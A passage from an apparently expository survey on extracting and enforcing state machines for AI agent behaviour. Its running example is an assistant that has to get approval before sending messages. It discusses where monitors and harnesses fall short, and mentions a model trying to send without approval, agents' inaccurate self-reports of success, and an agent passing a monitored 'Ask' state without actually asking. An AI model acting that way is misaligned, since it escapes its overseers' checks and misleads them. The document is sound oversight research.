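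Precision is hard to measure because a log contains no examples of impossible runs. Gold proved in 1967 that a learner who sees only accepted sequences cannot in general identify the automaton behind them, since those sequences never contradict a guess that accepts too much. In the small example, the recorded output "nothing" ruled out "send". Cho and colleagues put users' and agents' messages into a single sequence, so their method cannot use one output to rule out another in this way.

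They therefore invented runs that should fail. The machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of real runs with their steps shuffled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the machines allow few transitions and the runs are long. The software-repair machine has about 51 transitions out of 600 possible pairs of state and activity, and an average run has 87 steps. A random run of that length would almost certainly be rejected even if the machine wrongly allowed twice as many transitions.

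Small changes to a run are a better test. The machines rejected 90 to 100 percent of runs with one activity inserted, but only 61 to 98 percent of runs with one deleted. The weakness on deletions matters most here, because an assistant that skips its question produces a run with a step deleted. However, the agent might be able to produce some of the shortened runs, and accepting those would be correct.

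For the message assistant, merging states by last activity loses the waiting state. Suppose each of the three runs above occurs many times in its log. A yes usually follows a question and leads to a send, but sometimes it comes first. The merged machine has a single state for both kinds of yes, so it accepts the run "yes, send", which never happened. A checker would then report a violation that the assistant does not commit.

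For a safety requirement, such false alarms are the lesser problem. If the machine permits everything the agent can do and more besides, a proof that no permitted run contains an unapproved send also covers the agent. The danger lies in runs that the agent can produce and the machine lacks. Cho and colleagues prove that a machine with r transitions is complete with probability at least 1 − δ after

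N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

independent runs, if every transition appears in at least a share p of runs. With r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 693 runs. If the agent sends without approval in one run out of 10,000, the formula requires about 69,000 runs. And if the log contained a single unapproved send, the fourth step of the method would normally delete it as a digression. A filter that tidies a diagram of typical work is unsuitable for finding rare faults.

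### A language model that proposes the symbols

Fixed rules can sort tool calls by name, but many agents type free-form commands and read free-form replies. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort these commands and replies. The paper studies an agent that tests the security of deliberately vulnerable practice computers, with 20 runs on each of 12 machines. The language model proposes categories for the agent's actions and the computer's replies, merges categories that mean the same, then labels every step of every run. A learning program called Alergia builds a probabilistic state machine from the labelled runs.

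Alergia can keep two states with the same label apart if different things tend to follow them. Suppose the runs visited two states n₁ and n₂ times, and a certain next step followed f₁ and f₂ times. The standard test treats the states as compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

for every next step, and then compares the states that follow in the same way. The researcher chooses ε. At 0.005, the value Cho and colleagues used when they ran Alergia for comparison, the test could separate a yes that always leads to a send from a yes that never does once each had occurred 12 times. With 1,000 ordinary yeses, four stray ones would be enough. Alergia could therefore recover the waiting state, but with only 20 runs it may merge states that differ in less common ways.

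The machines showed some of the agent's habits. In one scenario, the agent finished the task immediately after the decisive observation in 30 percent of cases and explored further first in the rest. Another kind of observation often led to malformed commands. The machines were still too large to read comfortably, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cut one from 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest routes to success. A second method cut another machine from 41 states to seven, but an important step ended up inside a block of merged states.

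The labels were not compared with a person's judgement. The program prompts the language model again if a label has the wrong format, but this check does not catch an incorrect label in the right format. The same model performed the security tests and labelled them, so it might consistently misinterpret its own commands.

The best evidence for the labels is indirect. Smaller language models attempted the same tasks with and without advice from the machines. One model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts without advice, and in 23 when a program tracked its position in the machine and suggested one step at a time. A still smaller model went from 3 successes to 17. The labels must carry some useful information. However, the program also warned the models about repetition and dead ends, which may explain part of the improvement. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether people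 find the machines understandable.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) measured labelling accuracy directly. It reports that language models were very good at judging single propositions about a step, and calls this labelling critical to its method. Those propositions came from the requirement under test. In ATLAS, the model created the categories as well as applying them, so there were no reference labels to check its labels against.

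### Two alphabets, two machines

The state machine for the airline-support agent depends heavily on the choice of alphabet. When Cho and colleagues recorded only who was writing and whether a message called a tool, they got five activities and a machine with six states. This machine has two main loops, one in which the agent calls tools and reads the results, and one in which it talks with the customer. When the researchers recorded the name of each tool, they got 17 activities and a machine with 18 states.

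Suppose the airline requires the agent to look up a booking before changing it. One can check this on the larger machine, at least roughly, but not on the smaller one, which uses the same symbol for looking up and changing. If the airline also requires the customer's consent before a change, one can't check that on either machine, because both label every customer message "user text", whether it means yes or no. Fitness doesn't help in choosing a level of detail, since it stayed at 0.999 or above at every level tested.

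A shared vocabulary might make such machines easier to compare. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, propose a taxonomy of agent actions with ten main categories, such as planning, retrieval and evaluating, divided into 46 subcategories and 120 finer ones. They developed it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 further sentences. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87 for the main categories and 0.72 for the subcategories, where 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with the main human coder was 0.74 and 0.71, respectively. These figures are respectable, but 20 sentences is a small sample, and sentences from papers are tidier than records of an agent's runs.

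They also used a language model to apply the taxonomy to 100 runs from each of three agents. Two of these, SWE-agent and HyperAgent, both repair software, but their runs differed. Carrying out actions made up 29.5 percent of the labelled passages for SWE-agent and 17.3 percent for HyperAgent, while reasoning made up 15.7 percent for SWE-agent and 24.0 percent for HyperAgent. The developers of SWE-agent had earlier sorted its command sequences into five kinds, such as reproducing a fault and editing. A machine with a start state and one state per symbol would have six states for those five kinds and 11 for the ten main categories. The 24 activities of Cho and colleagues gave 25 states.

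All three could be accurate descriptions of SWE-agent, but they are useful for different questions, so someone who wants to approve a behaviour has to choose the symbols to suit the requirement. The taxonomy covers what the agent thinks and does, so for the message assistant it would need additions for the user's "yes" and "no".

### Essential steps from a few correct runs

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, need only two to ten runs, all known to be correct. They look for the steps that every successful run has to pass through. In their example, an agent opens a code editor and searches for text. A loading screen appears in only some runs, so it is optional, while the editor's main window appears in all of them.

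The program merges the runs into one graph. It compares screenshots by simple visual measures and asks a language model about doubtful pairs. It then finds the dominators of the final state, which are the states that lie on every path from the start to that state. A new run passes if it contains these states in the right order and ends in the final state, whatever else happens in between.

In a small test with artificial faults, the program learned from three correct runs and then correctly classified all 25 other runs, 14 of which had failed. The agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2 percent of the time. Eleven of the failures had the same cause, a missing extension in the editor, so the test shows little about other faults. The program was worse at explaining failures than at detecting them. It identified 8 of the 11 faults in the product but only 1 of the 3 mistakes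 by the agent.

Applied to correct runs of the message assistant, the method would show that the assistant always asks and receives a yes before it sends. This is close to a description of the single behaviour and much easier to read than a workflow with 25 states. But three runs are weak evidence that a step is essential. Even if the assistant asks in only 95 percent of correct runs, there is an 86 percent chance that all three runs will include the question.

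The test for new runs also does not detect forbidden steps. It can detect that an essential step is missing, but it allows extra steps anywhere. It would therefore pass the run "request, send, ask, yes, send", which has all the essential steps in the right order, even though the assistant sent one message without approval.

### A workflow or one behaviour

None of these machines isolates a behaviour the way the two-state table does. Cho and colleagues' machines cover everything an agent does in one kind of work. An ATLAS machine covers one task on one computer, and describes both the computer's replies and the agent's choices. Sharma and colleagues' machines describe what success at a task requires.

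To describe a single behaviour, one can delete everything from the log except requests, questions, answers, sends and drops, then learn a state machine from what remains. This machine would be small, and its symbols would have meanings. But the deletion could also remove the cause of a variation in the behaviour, such as a remark that the user is in a hurry.

Other researchers look for requirements instead of state machines. Specification mining searches logs for temporal formulas that always hold in them, such as "a yes precedes every send". *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) extends this to runs with variables of any type. Such a formula might specify that the message sent is the one the user confirmed, which the two-state table could not do for Anna and Ben. A mined formula still describes only the recorded runs.

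*Willful Disobedience* (2026) starts from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions rather than from recorded runs. A language model extracts concrete rules from them, including rules about order, and the system then checks the runs against these rules. The rules describe separate behaviours, but these are the behaviours the developer asked for, and the runs show only how often the agent complied. Similarly, *AgentLTL* (2026) scores runs against a written temporal formula. In one of its examples, two runs give the same correct answer, but in one of them the agent never retrieved any evidence, which a test of answers alone would miss.

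### After a model update

Developers often replace the language model inside an agent and keep the harness. Cho and colleagues tested how this affects the state machine, using the three customer-service collections, which contain runs of the same tasks by four models. One machine built from the runs of all four models had a fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs. They conclude that the machine's structure depends more on the harness than on the model.

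That result is not very surprising, because the machine was built from runs of every model. Building a machine from one model's runs and replaying another's on it is a more informative test. Average fitness was then 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for telecom support. The machines shared most of their structure, but in the airline task about one step in 26 had no counterpart in the other model's machine. Failure prediction was also worse between models (0.786) than within a model (0.877). All four models date from early 2025, so newer ones could differ more.

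Much of the shared structure is probably turn-taking. In the airline machine, a customer message always follows a message to the customer. An update to the agent would leave that pattern intact, but it could change whether the agent asks before it acts. An examiner would therefore need new runs after every update, even though rebuilding the machine takes milliseconds. Replaying the new runs on the old machine would still be useful, because it lists every transition that the previous version never made.

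### Writing the state diagram first

Developers can avoid part of this work by writing the state diagram themselves and forcing the agent to follow it. In *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2023), the user lists the states and combines them in a formula with the operators "next", "until" and "or", and a program converts the formula into a state machine. For a common type of agent, the formula requires a question, then a loop of thought, action, action input and observation until a final thought, and then an answer.

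A monitor checks the language model's text in pieces as the model writes. Each state in the state machine has a label, such as "[Action]", and the monitor uses these labels to track the model's current state. If the model moves to a state that the state machine does not allow, the monitor cuts off the text at that point, adds the beginning of a permitted label and lets the model continue. The monitor needs no access to the model's internal values, so it works with commercial models.

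Later systems control tool calls in a similar way. In *Soteria* (2026), the program blocks any tool call that the current state does not allow and returns an error message listing the permitted actions, and the model tries again. In one example run, a model tries to skip a required check, is refused, and then makes the check. The rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can also refer to stored data, such as whether an order's payment method is unchanged, assuming that no other program changes the data in the meantime.

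*MarkovSim* (2026) describes the agents most similar to the message assistant. They prepare engineering simulations, and their diagram has a state called ASK_HUMAN. The planning agent drafts a plan in one state, moves to ASK_HUMAN for information or a review, and returns with the engineer's reply. It can hand over the plan only after the engineer has approved it.

Someone still has to write the diagram. Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda (2026), in *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0*, use a language model to draft state machines from written requirements and study ways to repair the drafts. The system in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) goes further by having the agent's own model turn the user's request into rules, but these rules can differ between attempts. A developer's fixed diagram does not vary in this way, and an examiner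 can read it in advance.

A written diagram is better than an extracted one for specifying the order of tool calls. If an agent can send messages only through a tool that the harness unlocks after approval, the approval requirement holds in every run, including unlogged ones, and still holds if the model changes. Nobody has to estimate the diagram's fitness or precision, because the harness enforces it.

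Like a shield, the harness can enforce the rule only if it correctly recognises a yes and controls every way of sending. The model also still chooses what to write in each state. In the system of Crouse and colleagues, an agent could reach a state labelled "[Ask]" and write "I will send this now" without asking anything.

The harness's record of blocked calls gives some evidence of what the model would do without the diagram, which matters if a developer later removes the restriction or uses the model elsewhere. If the record shows that the model tried to send a message before asking for approval in 300 of 10,000 runs, the restriction prevented 300 unapproved messages, and the model had not reliably learned the behaviour the diagram describes.
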